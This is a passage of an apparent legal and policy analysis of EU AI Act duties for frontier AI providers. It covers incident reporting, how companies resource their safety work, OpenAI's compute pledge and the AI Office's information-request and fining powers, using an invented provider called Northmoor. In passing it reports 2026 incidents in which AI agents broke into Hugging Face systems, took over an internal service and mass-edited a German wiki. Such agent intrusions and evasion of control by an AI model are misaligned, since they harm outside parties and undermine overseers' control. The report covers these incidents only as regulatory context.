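Anthropic thus transferred engineers in April in response to a risk it had recognised, and it admits in its post that it fell short in checking evaluations and training environments. OpenAI has admitted that it missed signals and that responsibilities were unclear, but not that it lacked resources. Its changes don't prove that it did, because a company may reasonably spend more after learning that its models are more dangerous than it thought.

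### Serious incident or near miss?

Article 3(49) of the AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations intended to protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Cyberattacks are not on this list. The Code sets a five-day deadline for them, but under its glossary, the Act's definition prevails where the two conflict.

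On one reading, a cyberattack is a serious incident only if it causes one of the four harms, and the Code only shortens the deadline in such cases. On another, signatories have agreed to treat every serious cybersecurity breach as a serious incident. The first reading fits the glossary better, but the second fits the Code's purpose better because an attack on a company's servers is one of the clearest warnings that a model is hard to control.

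The Hugging Face breach could qualify even on the first reading, if the damage to the company's systems counts as serious harm to property. Anthropic's case might involve fundamental rights if the database held personal data about people in the EU. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future ones may not be.

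The Act's exclusion for research and testing might also apply, since OpenAI never meant to release the model that did most of the damage. The involvement of GPT-5.6 Sol weakens that defence. Commitment 9 also applies "along the entire model lifecycle", which under the Code includes development before release.

The Code defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. This definition better fits the events of late June and early July, when agents had taken control of an internal service but, as far as OpenAI knew, had not harmed anyone outside the company. It hardly fits the breach, since the agents did get into Hugging Face's systems. Signatories do not have to report a near miss on its own, but they must consider it when they identify risks, and reassess their Framework if it suggests that a model's risks are no longer acceptable.

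### What the Commission was told

| Incident | Company became aware | What is known about notice to the Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach | 20 July | OpenAI told the Commission before publishing the news on 21 July |
| intrusions by Claude models | 24 July | Anthropic told the Commission before publishing the news on 30 July |
| agents' use of a German wiki | not public | the Commission had received a report by 7 September |
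| "RubyGems" incident | not public | the AI Office knew of it, but OpenAI had filed no formal report |

The first two rows are based on remarks by Commission officials, reported on 31 July in CNA's *EU says necessary to monitor high risk AI systems*. Going by those dates, OpenAI gave notice well within five days. Anthropic's five days ended on 29 July, so it may have been on time or a day late. However, the officials described informal contact, and a briefing may not include all the information that the Code requires in an initial report.

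The wiki case shows that an incident can go on for weeks. According to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026), four researchers found that 3,103 agents identifying themselves as OpenAI systems had made 14,666 changes to a German wiki for developers between 11 May and 2 July. A Commission spokesman confirmed that OpenAI had sent an incident report but would not say when. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026), a commentary from a training company, questions whether the Act required the report.

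OpenAI filed no formal report in the RubyGems case, according to a Commission spokesperson quoted in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The article adds that the law is not entirely clear on how severe an incident must be to require reporting.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in August. *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) reported in October, citing Euronews, that the Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the attacks and that lawyers disagreed about how far the Act reaches.

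Until someone settles that question, a signatory has to decide within days whether an unclear event is reportable, so its incident team needs quick access to lawyers as well as engineers. Under recital (j), a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, so it is sensible to report when in doubt.

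## What signatories have published about their resourcing

A signatory can follow the Code without publishing any figures on staff, money or computing power. In the European Commission's text, Measure 1.1(3) requires the Framework to describe how the company allocates responsibility for systemic risk "as specified in Commitment 8". The measure refers only to responsibility, so a signatory that lists only the responsible people has probably met this requirement, although one could argue that the description should also mention resources because Commitment 8 covers them too.

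Signatories must give the AI Office an unredacted copy of their Framework within five business days of approving it. But Measure 10.2 requires them to publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks, and they can leave out sensitive commercial information. A signatory does not have to publish a summary of its Framework if all its models count as similarly safe or safer than a reference model.

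Some figures on resources are sensitive. If a company published that its safety teams use 5,000 processors and that this is 4% of its capacity, competitors could work out that it has 125,000. The percentage alone would reveal much less, as would the number of people on the risk team. A public summary without such figures is weak evidence that a company devotes few resources to managing risk, because the version it gave the AI Office may contain more detail.

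A Framework can easily include a section on resourcing. METR's template has the heading "Allocation of appropriate resources" between its headings on responsibilities and risk culture. OpenAI's public summary has no such heading, and its section on responsibility is one page long.

### Who decides how much the work gets

OpenAI (2026) announced its *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May 2026. The document is both the company's public summary for the Code and its framework under California's law on frontier AI. In it, OpenAI names OpenAI Ireland Limited as the provider of its systemic-risk models in the EU and makes that company's board responsible for overseeing systemic risk "for EU purposes". For more detail, the document refers readers to an appendix of OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on severe risks.

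That appendix contains OpenAI's clearest published statement on resources. "OpenAI Leadership", meaning the CEO or someone the CEO designates, makes the final decisions on releases and is responsible for "Resourcing the implementation of the Preparedness Framework". The only example of such resourcing is additional work on safeguards where necessary.

The Irish directors therefore oversee systemic risk, while the group's chief executive decides what resources the work gets. This can satisfy Measure 8.2, since a board can oversee a decision that somebody else takes, but the board would need to see the figures and have some way of objecting. OpenAI's summary does not cover whether the Irish board sees the safety budget or what happens if the directors think it too small. The Safety and Security Committee, part of the board further up the group, has more obvious leverage because it can demand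 reports from the leadership and that board can reverse a decision.

OpenAI also has an internal Safety Advisory Group that reviews the evidence on each model and makes recommendations. It can recommend "longer-term changes or investments" that upcoming models will need to keep the remaining risk acceptable, so it can at least ask for resources before a shortage develops. The group's position is not strong, because the leadership appoints its members for one-year terms, picks its chair, and can decide without it. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described the group's role rather loosely, stating that the company's determinations "may be reviewed" with the group and overseen by the committee.

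These arrangements could change soon. In August 2026, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported that OpenAI was preparing a new version of its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI had written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the "Critical" level. But when OpenAI first placed a model at that level, in *Path to Astra* on 1 September 2026, it still linked to the 2025 version.

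Anthropic comes closer to the wording of Measure 8.2. Under version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since 8 July, a Responsible Scaling Officer oversees the policy's implementation, "including the allocation of sufficient resources". "Sufficient" describes a result, so Anthropic is promising more than a budget discussion. But the policy does not explain how to determine whether resources are sufficient. Anthropic also limits the yearly outside review to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so a reviewer could confirm that the officer looked at the allocation without judging whether it was enough.

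The same officer approves decisions to develop and release models, and may also have a research job. AI Productivity, a news site, reported in October 2024 that Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the Chief Science Officer, was taking over the post from Sam McCandlish, the Chief Technology Officer. The 2026 policy describes the holder only as "a designated member of staff". If the officer still has a senior research job and also holds the Code's support and monitoring function, Anthropic could not rely on the presumption in Measure 8.1, which requires that function to be separate from research and product development. Combining the roles could still help, because a chief scientist would probably get processors faster than a risk officer whom the researchers hardly know.

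Anthropic may use a document other than its Responsible Scaling Policy to comply with the Code. In December 2025 it announced that it would use a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for California's law "and other regulatory requirements", and that the older policy would remain voluntary. The new framework, as described that month, covered cyber offence, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, sabotage and loss of control. By July 2026, Anthropic had added harmful manipulation, the only one of the Code's four specified risks that had been missing, which suggests that the framework is meant for Europe too. The officer's duties in the voluntary policy therefore show how Anthropic organises the work, but they may not match what it has told the AI Office.

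### The four functions at four signatories

The table covers OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. The Google and xAI entries rely on a comparison that the Future of Life Institute published in November 2025, so they describe the 2025 frameworks. None of the four companies' documents closely follows the Code's division into four functions, and the placement of some roles is a matter of interpretation.

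| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight | board of OpenAI Ireland Limited; Safety and Security Committee | board of directors, with regular briefings for the Long-Term Benefit Trust | Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, with other internal councils | no body identified |
| Ownership | CEO or a designee | Responsible Scaling Officer, who approves model decisions | not clear | designated "risk owners" |
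| Support and monitoring | Safety Advisory Group | Responsible Scaling Officer | AGI Safety Council | no body identified |
| Assurance | legal and compliance reviews; outside audits of security | internal reviews; roughly yearly outside review of procedure | auditing appears only as an example of a safeguard | none mentioned |
| Does the holder also run research or product? | the CEO runs the whole company; not stated for the advisory group | not stated in 2026; in 2024 the officer was also Chief Science Officer | not stated | not stated |
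| Words on resources | "Resourcing the implementation of the Preparedness Framework"; for security, "a risk-based approach to allocate resources effectively" | "the allocation of sufficient resources" | none in the comparison | none in the comparison |

The trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial stake in Anthropic. The trust can elect members of the company's board and will eventually be able to appoint a majority. It is the most independent of management among the oversight arrangements in the table, but briefings on risk may not include budgets.

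Assurance is the weakest area in what signatories have published. OpenAI's security audits cover only part of what the Code means by assurance, and Anthropic's outside review checks whether the company followed its procedures, not whether they are adequate. This gap matters particularly for resources, because a chief executive who has set a tight budget is unlikely to tell the board that it is too tight.

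The Future of Life Institute looked at eight developers, five of which had published a safety framework, and compared those frameworks, without scoring them, with the Code's measures on decision-making, advice, audit, oversight, culture and transparency. The decision-making row quotes Measure 8.2, but its company entries describe who approves a release and don't cover staff, money or compute. The comparison is therefore useful for finding missing roles but gives little evidence of whether existing roles have enough resources. It is also out of date for two of the four companies. It used version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which Anthropic completely rewrote in February 2026, and it predates OpenAI's summary for the Code.

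A dispute from August 2026 is hard for the public to settle without staffing figures. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says the team remains. The team did work that the Code would class as support and monitoring, such as compiling the GPT-5 safeguards report that went to the Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI's summary for the Code mentions a Head of Preparedness, who may propose changes to it, but not a team or its size. Both accounts could be partly true if, say, most of the staff had moved to other departments and a few had stayed. Headcounts from before and after July, and a list of the tasks that moved with the staff, would settle most of the argument.

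### The few figures that companies have given

Z.ai, a Chinese developer for which the Future of Life Institute found no published safety framework, supplied the only headcount in the comparison, 20 to 30 full-time technical staff in its safety teams. These teams include the post-training team, which works on the stage after a model's basic training. Post-training usually serves to make a model more useful as well as safer, so nobody can compare this headcount with another company's without knowing how many of these staff work on safety and for how much of their time.

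Anthropic has published a specific commitment on access to information, one of the four kinds of resources in Measure 8.2. It will share each final Risk Report, its periodic assessment of the risks from its models, in unredacted form with at least 200 employees. This commitment is easy to check, but it is weaker than the one it replaced. Until July 2026, Anthropic had promised the unredacted report to all staff with regular clearance, who now get a minimally redacted version. The company explains that some information is too sensitive to share that widely, especially as it grows. Because the minimum is fixed at 200, the share of staff guaranteed the full report will shrink if the company keeps hiring. At OpenAI, employees may request a summary of a model's test results and of the advisory group's recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive information.

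Anthropic also specified an amount of compute in its first policy, from 2023, which provided for using 1% to draw out a model's full abilities in tests. In October 2024 the company replaced this with a general requirement to match the effort an adversary would be likely to make, explaining that specific methods can become outdated as research moves on. The newer requirement fits the purpose better, since a likely attacker's effort does not depend on how much a company spent on training, but it is much harder to check from outside.

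The same revision contains evidence for and against numerical targets. The first policy required evaluations every three months. Anthropic found that this forced its teams to test often at the expense of testing thoroughly, so it extended the interval to six months. But Anthropic also reported in 2024 that its most recent evaluations had finished three days late, a small lapse it could notice and admit only because the deadline was exact. If the requirement is only for "sufficient resources", a company can fall well short without anyone being able to say by how much or since when.

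Some promises give no number but can still be partly checked. Anthropic plans to "resource and complete" what it calls moonshot research projects, which look for unconventional ways to protect its systems from the best-equipped attackers. In April 2026 it announced that it had launched the projects and replaced the launch goal with more detailed ones. It classes such goals as public targets rather than hard commitments. Outsiders can hold Anthropic to its claim that the projects exist, but a project would count as launched whether it had two engineers or fifty.

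In its summary, OpenAI similarly claims "27/7/365 incident response capabilities", presumably a slip for 24/7/365. The company gives no headcount for its security staff, but cover at all hours implies a minimum number of people to fill the shifts.

### OpenAI's promise of 20% of its compute

The best-known numerical promise predates the Code. In July 2023, OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to find ways to control AI systems much more intelligent than people, and pledged 20% of the compute it had secured by then to this work over four years.

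The team lasted ten months. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved it. Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes struggled to get compute. Fortune then reported, citing people familiar with the team, that it had never received close to 20% and that OpenAI's leadership had repeatedly refused its requests for more processors.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed with Leike that the company had more to do on safety. That summer he restated the pledge as a commitment of at least 20% of computing resources to safety efforts across the company. He presented this as what OpenAI had promised in 2023, but the two versions can imply very different amounts of computing.

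The **base** is the total from which the 20% is calculated. In the original pledge, it was the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, a fixed quantity that the company did not publish. It was also unclear whether "secured" included processors that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received. If OpenAI had 10,000 processors in July 2023 and 200,000 four years later, "20% for safety" would mean 2,000 processors under the original pledge, or 1% of the later total. Under the restated version, applied to the later total, it would mean 40,000.

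The **period** was four years, with no schedule. OpenAI could have given the team 20% from the start, or very little at first and most of it in the last year. On the second reading, even a team that had received almost nothing by May 2024 could not prove that the company had broken its promise, because more than three years remained. A yearly minimum would have removed this excuse. But when OpenAI dissolved the team, it became hard to see how the company could still keep the promise as most people had understood it.

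The range of work that counts also changed, from one named team to "safety efforts across the entire company". One team's compute use is fairly simple to measure, since companies already track it to allocate processors. The wider category could include training a chatbot to refuse harmful requests, filtering its output, or looking for fraud among customers. All of these are arguably safety work, and a company would do most of them for commercial reasons. OpenAI might well have been devoting 20% to this wider category already. The Code's drafters worried about this kind of relabelling when they dropped their own target for safety research.

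The change of definition is defensible because safety work has spread across many teams, and a promise of compute to a single team may stop making sense if the company reorganises. But a company that widens the definition needs to publish what it includes, and ideally also the result under the old definition, so that readers can tell whether safety work received more compute or the company only counted more work as safety.

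Neither of OpenAI's two frameworks makes a comparable promise. The chief executive has the power to provide resources, and the summary for the Code gives no share of compute, budget or staff. The nearest thing to a current figure comes from *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), which reported in August 2026 that OpenAI's new monitoring had a compute overhead of about 20%. The match with the old pledge is a coincidence, and the two percentages measure different things. If the monitored work uses half of a company's compute, a 20% overhead on that work adds only 10% to the total.

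OpenAI has not promised to keep the overhead at 20%, and it would be a mistake to ask for that, because a more efficient monitor could do the same job with less compute. But this kind of figure is in some ways more useful than the 2023 pledge, since it applies to a defined task. By November 2026, OpenAI was monitoring its frontier models in most settings, including every internal use in which a model has access to tools. A reader who knew what the 20% was a percentage of could ask whether the compute covers all of that activity, and whether it increases enough when the activity doubles.

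## What the AI Office can ask about staffing and budgets

The AI Office can ask a provider how many people work on systemic risk and what their budget is, although no provision explicitly requires providers to supply these figures. This power comes from Article 91 of the AI Act. According to the European Commission's *Article 91* page, the Commission may request the documentation a provider has drawn up under Articles 53 and 55, "or any additional information that is necessary" to assess whether the provider complies with the Act.

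Signatories' model reports describe what resources their evaluators had, and the EU AI Act Newsletter's *The August Countdown* includes these reports among the documents that the AI Office can demand. Most other figures on staff and money count as additional information, so the AI Office has to be able to explain why it needs them.

Staffing figures can be necessary even though Article 55 has no rule on staff, because they are evidence of how well the provider carried out its duties. Similarly, a food inspector may ask for a restaurant's rota to find out who checked the fridges, even if no law fixes the number of cooks.

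The provider may have to produce figures that it does not yet have, such as a count of the people who work on systemic risk. Article 91(5) requires it to supply the information requested, and "information" in that article covers more than existing documents.

### What a request must contain

Under Article 91(4), a request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline, and indicate the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the provider before sending the request, but the provider has no right to one.

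The AI Office will probably ask about staffing and budgets in conversation before it writes a formal letter. The Commission's FAQ, *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, describes "technical compliance dialogues" as a first tool of choice, with the formal powers available where these are not sufficient. A wrong headcount in a formal reply can lead to a fine under the rule on Article 91 requests, but that rule does not cover answers given in an informal meeting.

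Article 91 sets no minimum time for a reply. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) mainly deals with model evaluations and fines, but it also contains some general rules on deadlines. It took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). The Commission must consider all the relevant facts and interests when it sets a deadline and may grant an extension if the provider gives reasons before the deadline passes. The period starts on the working day after the event that triggers it. Providers normally submit replies digitally with a qualified electronic signature. A reply counts as received on the day the Commission sends its acknowledgement, so one sent at the last minute may count as late.

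People with legal authority to represent the company must supply the answers. Lawyers may do so on its behalf, but the company remains fully responsible for any mistake. The person who signs a statement on the risk team's budget may therefore never have worked with that team, in which case they will need someone who has worked with it to check the statement.

### The limits on a request

The main limit on these requests is that the information must be necessary. The provider can check this against the stated purpose, because a question unrelated to that purpose is hard to call necessary. EU competition law gives the Commission similar powers, and in 2016 the Court of Justice annulled a request to the cement maker HeidelbergCement because the Commission had explained its reasons too vaguely. That case concerned a different law and a formal decision, but it suggests that "to assess compliance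 with the AI Act" would be a poor statement of purpose for twenty questions about budgets.

Proportionality is a general principle of EU law, so it applies to all of the Commission's requests, even though Article 91 mentions it only for those that the scientific panel, the group of experts advising the AI Office, asks the Commission to make. A demand for every email about hiring would be disproportionate if a two-page table would give the Commission the information it needs.

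Competition law also gives companies some protection against self-incrimination. In *Orkem* (1989), the Court held that the Commission may compel a company to provide facts and documents, but not answers that amount to admitting an infringement. The same rule probably applies here, in which case the AI Office can ask a company how many analysts it had in May but cannot force it to agree that this was too few.

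The AI Act's confidentiality rules restrict what the Commission does with a staffing figure after receiving it, but they do not give the provider a reason to withhold the figure. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 78* reproduces the duty of the Commission, and of everyone else who applies the Act, to protect confidential business information and trade secrets. SpringLex's *Article 78 Confidentiality* contains the related duties to keep the data secure and to delete it once it is no longer needed.

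Such figures might reach people outside the Commission if it wanted to fine a company and compared that company's risk team with those of its competitors. The Commission would then have to give the company redacted versions of the competitors' documents mentioned in its preliminary findings. Named outside lawyers and technical experts acting for the company could normally see the full versions under strict terms. The Commission can withhold a document in exceptional cases, but a provider should still mark its staffing data as a business secret when it replies.

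A provider that objects to a question has few formal remedies. It can ask the AI Office to narrow the question or extend the deadline. If it refuses to answer, it risks a fine, which the Court of Justice can cancel or reduce.

The AI Office also has a practical reason to ask for little, because its staff must read the replies. Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office work on AI safety*, reports staff numbers well below those the Code's chairs and vice-chairs had recommended. An office of that size would gain more from ten comparable figures from each provider than from large volumes of board papers.

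### A request on resources, item by item

Northmoor, the invented signatory from earlier sections, released a new model in March 2027. Suppose that outside researchers soon find the model much better at attacking networks than Northmoor had reported. The AI Office sends a request under Article 91(1) covering the six months before release. The request's stated purpose is to assess whether Northmoor evaluated the model and mitigated its cyber risks as Article 55(1)(a) and (b) require. The table shows what the AI Office might ask for and how the answer would differ for a provider that had not signed the Code.

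| Information requested | Northmoor (signatory) | Non-signatory |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Who assessed and mitigated the cyber risk, whom they report to, and what other jobs they hold | well founded | well founded, but the provider need not use the Code's four functions |
| 2. Full-time equivalents working on evaluation, safeguards, monitoring and incidents, by month | well founded | well founded |
| 3. Working days, test runs and computing power used for the cyber evaluations | well founded; partly in the Model Report already | well founded |
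| 4. Alerts and flagged conversations that nobody reviewed within seven days | well founded for this model and its test versions | well founded, with the same restriction |
| 5. The money and compute that each risk function requested, what it received, and the reasons for any difference | well founded | contestable without a specific doubt about the results |
| 6. Board papers and minutes on these allocations | well founded for the relevant passages | contestable |
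| 7. Hiring and compute plans for the next 12 months | partly well founded | contestable |
| 8. Total research spending and the share that goes to safety | contestable | contestable |
| 9. Names and salaries of risk staff | contestable | contestable |
| 10. A statement on whether resources were inadequate | contestable | contestable |

Items 1 to 4 are the strongest because they concern the work itself. If three people had eight working days to test a model for cyber offence, that helps explain anything they missed. This information is relevant whether or not the provider signed the Code, since Article 55 requires all providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate those models and mitigate the risks. The number of unread alerts may be the most useful figure, because the AI Office can use it to identify a staff shortage without deciding how large a team should be.

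The difference between signatories and non-signatories is clearer for item 5. Northmoor has agreed in Measure 8.2 that its board will oversee the allocation of appropriate resources, so the AI Office can hardly check adherence without seeing the allocation. A non-signatory has made no such commitment and can reply that only its results matter. That reply is reasonable at the start of an inquiry but less convincing once there is evidence that the evaluation failed, because the reason for the failure then matters.

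A non-signatory can also lose this argument by citing a large, well-funded safety team as evidence that it complies, because that makes the team's size and funding relevant. In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission warns non-signatories to expect more requests for information, because the AI Office knows less about how they comply. They may therefore receive more questions than signatories do, though the AI Office has a somewhat weaker basis for asking them about budgets.

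When a signatory assesses whether its Framework is adequate, it must consider how it expects to develop and use its models over the next 12 months. The AI Office can therefore ask Northmoor whether it expects its monitoring to keep up with a larger model. It has less reason to ask for a complete hiring plan. Recital (d) in the European Commission's text of the Code treats information about future business activities as subject to change, so Northmoor would not have misled anyone merely because it planned to hire twelve people and later hired eight.

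A provider could contest a request for its total research spending because Measure 8.2 ties resources to risk, not company size. The AI Office could still ask something narrower, such as how much the compute used for research has grown since the board last reviewed the risk team's allocation. Names and salaries add little if the AI Office already has job titles, qualifications and reporting lines. It has a stronger case for requesting bonus criteria, at least from signatories, because Measure 8.3 lists incentives among the indicators of a healthy risk culture.

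Whether the AI Office can make the request in item 10 depends mostly on its wording. The AI Office can ask Northmoor for the analysis on which its board based the allocation, but asking Northmoor to confirm that the allocation was inadequate would be asking for an admission.

A provider could also object to questions about an older model that is still in its transition period, unless the same team looks after a newer one.

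### Board papers and Measure 10.1

Article 91 lets the AI Office ask for records, but a company can only hand over records that exist. Measure 10.1 partly addresses this by requiring signatories to keep track of the "processes, measures, and key decisions" that form part of their systemic risk assessment and mitigation, so that they can show the AI Office, on request, that they follow the Safety and Security chapter. They need not keep this information in one place and may compile it when the AI Office asks.

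Whether a board's decision on the risk team's budget is such a key decision depends on what counts as mitigation. A signatory could argue that a budget comes before the risk assessment and is not part of it, just as buying a microscope is not part of an experiment. It could add that almost every decision in an AI company affects risk somehow, so a broad reading would require it to track everything from office leases to subscription prices.

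The better reading is that the decision is covered, because the Code treats Measure 8.2 as a governance mitigation. The purpose of Measure 10.1 also supports this reading, since a signatory that kept no record of its allocation could not show that its board had overseen it. The word "key" excludes routine decisions, such as those about office leases. Approving five analysts when the Chief Risk Officer asked for twenty is a key decision, but replacing an analyst who resigned is not.

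It does not follow that every board paper is covered. Measure 10.1 refers to decisions, and a board paper usually contains much else. The budget paper for a company like Northmoor might have eighty pages, of which two concern the risk functions. Northmoor could meet the measure with a short entry for each decision:

- the date, and who decided;
- what the risk function requested and what it received;
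- the reasons for any difference, and which work would stop or wait as a result;
- when the board would look at the matter again.

Measure 10.1 does not list these items, and a signatory could probably comply with less. But if the entry contains only an amount, the AI Office is likely to ask for the underlying paper as additional information under Article 91. With a fuller entry, the signatory may not have to hand over the paper.

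A non-signatory has no duty to keep such a record and can truthfully answer that none exists. A signatory that gives the same answer has not followed the Code on this point. It cannot be fined for that alone, since the Code is not part of the Act, but it will find it harder to rely on the Code to prove that it complies with Article 55.

### Reports from staff and business customers

The AI Office has to suspect a shortage of staff or money before it can ask good questions about it. Public documents contain little information about resources, so the first hint will often have to come from someone who works for the provider.

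The Commission opened a whistleblower tool in November 2025. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), people who work with providers of AI systems or general-purpose models can use it to report possible violations securely, and the AI Office treats their reports as confidential. Companies that build AI systems on another company's model can complain about the model's provider through a separate channel. These companies would rarely know how many analysts the provider employs, but they might know, for example, that it took three weeks to answer a report of a dangerous fault.

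A report about a shortage of staff or computing power is more useful if it names the work that was skipped. For example, an analyst at Northmoor could report that the team skipped its planned tests of a model version without safeguards because it had no computing power that month. This connects the shortage to a duty in Article 55, whereas a report that the team is overworked does not yet describe a violation of the Act. The AI Office would also know which month and which test to ask about, and it could more easily defend such a precise question as necessary.

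But a precise question can expose the AI Office's source. If only four people knew that the Chief Risk Officer had asked for twenty analysts on 14 January, and the AI Office requests "the paper of 14 January", Northmoor will know to look for the leak among those four. To protect its source, the AI Office may need to ask for all staffing requests made over a year. This may explain why some of its demands look too broad to the company.

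An EU directive, which member states have written into their own laws, protects whistleblowers from retaliation. It is less clear how much these laws help an engineer in San Francisco, where many of the people with relevant knowledge live. Signatories also promise not to retaliate in Measure 8.3 of the Code, but only as one example of a healthy risk culture.

### From a request to an order or a fine

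If the answers are unsatisfactory, the Commission has stronger powers, but none of them was designed for a shortage of staff.

| Power | When the Commission can use it | What it could do about resources |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluate the model (Article 92) | the information it has is insufficient, or it wants to investigate a systemic risk | reveal what the provider's own tests missed |
| Request compliance with Articles 53 and 54 (Article 93(1)(a)) | where necessary and appropriate | improve the documentation |
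| Request mitigation measures (Article 93(1)(b)) | an Article 92 evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk at Union level | possibly require staff or computing power |
| Restrict, withdraw or recall the model (Article 93(1)(c)) | where necessary and appropriate | nothing directly |
| Make a provider's commitments binding (Article 93(3)) | the provider offers them in a structured dialogue | fix numbers that the provider itself proposed |
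| Impose a fine (Article 101) | the provider infringed the Act or obstructed the Commission, intentionally or negligently | make a shortage expensive |

An evaluation under Article 92 tests the model rather than the company's organisation, but it can still provide good evidence about resources. If the Commission's experts need only four weeks to find a dangerous ability that the provider's team missed, the provider will have to explain whether its people lacked time, skill or access. Under the implementing regulation, the experts' access can extend to the model's weights and to everything the provider's employees can use, and the Commission may require the provider to switch off logging of the experts' activity.

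The regulation also allows the Commission to specify minimum performance, latency and throughput for this access. Throughput is the amount of work a model does in a given time, so this is one of the few places in the scheme where the Commission can demand a definite amount of computing capacity. This power applies to the Commission's own tests, not to the tests the provider runs.

#### Can the Commission order a provider to hire?

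According to the European Commission's *Article 93* page, Article 93(1)(a) covers only Articles 53 and 54. Article 53 sets out the duties of every general-purpose AI provider, and Article 54 requires providers outside the EU to appoint a representative in the Union. The Commission can therefore use Article 93(1)(a) to make a company complete its technical documentation, but not to make it add people to its risk team, because the provision does not cover Article 55.

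An order to add staff would therefore have to use Article 93(1)(b). The Commission must first evaluate the model, and the evaluation must give rise to serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk at Union level. If the model passes the evaluation, having a small team would not be enough to meet this condition. Even if the condition is met, the provider could argue that hiring is not a mitigation measure because it doesn't change the model until the new staff act. The Code's category of governance mitigations supports the opposite view, but a non-signatory has not accepted the Code's glossary. The Commission would have a stronger case if it ordered a result, such as reviewing every severe alert within an hour, and let the provider work out how many people that requires.

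Oddly, the text sets no such condition on the power to restrict or withdraw a model. On paper, the Commission could take a model off the market without an evaluation, but would need one to order a milder mitigation measure. Proportionality would make it hard for the Commission to use the harsher power simply because the milder one was unavailable.

The implementing regulation adds interim measures for urgent cases, including keeping a model off the market. These require both a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act covers and an infringement that is apparent at first sight, so a thin staffing table alone would not be enough.

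Binding commitments may be the most realistic way to secure a specific staffing or budget figure. In a structured dialogue, a provider that wants to avoid an order could offer to keep at least twelve analysts on monitoring and to reserve a fixed amount of compute for safety tests over two years. If the Commission accepts the offer, it can make the commitments binding by decision and declare that it has no further grounds for action. The commitments must be mitigation measures that address a systemic risk, so the question of whether hiring counts as one could arise here too, but a provider that made the offer would be unlikely to raise it. If the provider breaks its commitments, the Commission can reopen any fining proceedings that it had closed.

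#### Fines

The European Commission's *Article 101* caps fines at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% cap is higher once turnover passes €500 million. Northmoor, with a turnover of €2 billion, could be fined up to €60 million.

The same maximum fine applies whether a provider fails its Article 55 duties or answers an Article 91 request incorrectly. Northmoor may lawfully have a team of five if five are enough for the work. But if it negligently reports fifteen because it counted ten product engineers who spend one afternoon a month on safety, it could be fined for the answer even though its staffing was adequate. A company should therefore define what it counts as a full-time equivalent and include the definition in its reply.

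The Commission can fine a provider for infringing Article 55 without an evaluation or a prior order, but it must show intent or negligence. Information on resources may matter most here. Suppose Northmoor's evaluation fell below the state of the art. If its board had read a warning that five analysts could not do the work, and had approved five anyway without dropping any tasks, the failure would look negligent. If the board had given the team everything it asked for and the team had made an honest mistake, negligence would be harder to show.

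When setting a fine, the Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, as well as any commitments made under a code of practice. Article 101 does not specify whether these commitments raise or lower the fine. They will usually help a signatory that kept them, but may count against one that promised appropriate resources and knowingly withheld them.

The Commission sends the provider its preliminary findings before making any decision, and the provider has at least 21 days to respond in no more than 50 pages, plus evidence. The Commission can impose a fine within five years of the conduct, or of the date it ended if it was ongoing. A request for information restarts the five years, but the total cannot exceed ten years, not counting time spent in court. Budget records from 2027 could therefore still matter in the mid-2030s.

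### The first requests, August to December 2026

The Commission used its new powers within a month, making formal requests in late August. On 31 July, an official had told reporters that the Commission was in contact with OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents and would see whether it needed to follow up "more formally", according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

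Sources disagree about the exact date. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives Monday 24 August, while an article on the legal site Mondaq gives 29 August. The later date cannot be right, because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* (2026), published on 26 August, quotes Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, as confirming that the Commission had used its powers that week. Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) mentions a message that Virkkunen posted on LinkedIn on the weekend of 29 and 30 August, which may be the source of the confusion.

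They also disagree about who the "more than 30" companies were. Mondaq applies the number only to companies that received questions on copyright and training data. The Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, used it for all recipients. TecnoAndroid's *AI Act, la Commissione UE scrive a oltre 30 aziende di IA* quotes him, in Italian, telling the press that the Commission had sent requests to more than 30 AI companies in two main areas. His account should prevail, since he spoke for the institution that sent the requests. Most recipients probably did get questions on copyright, though, because few providers have systemic-risk models.

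Regnier named the two areas as the safety and security of models, and copyright. Mondaq gives more detail on each:

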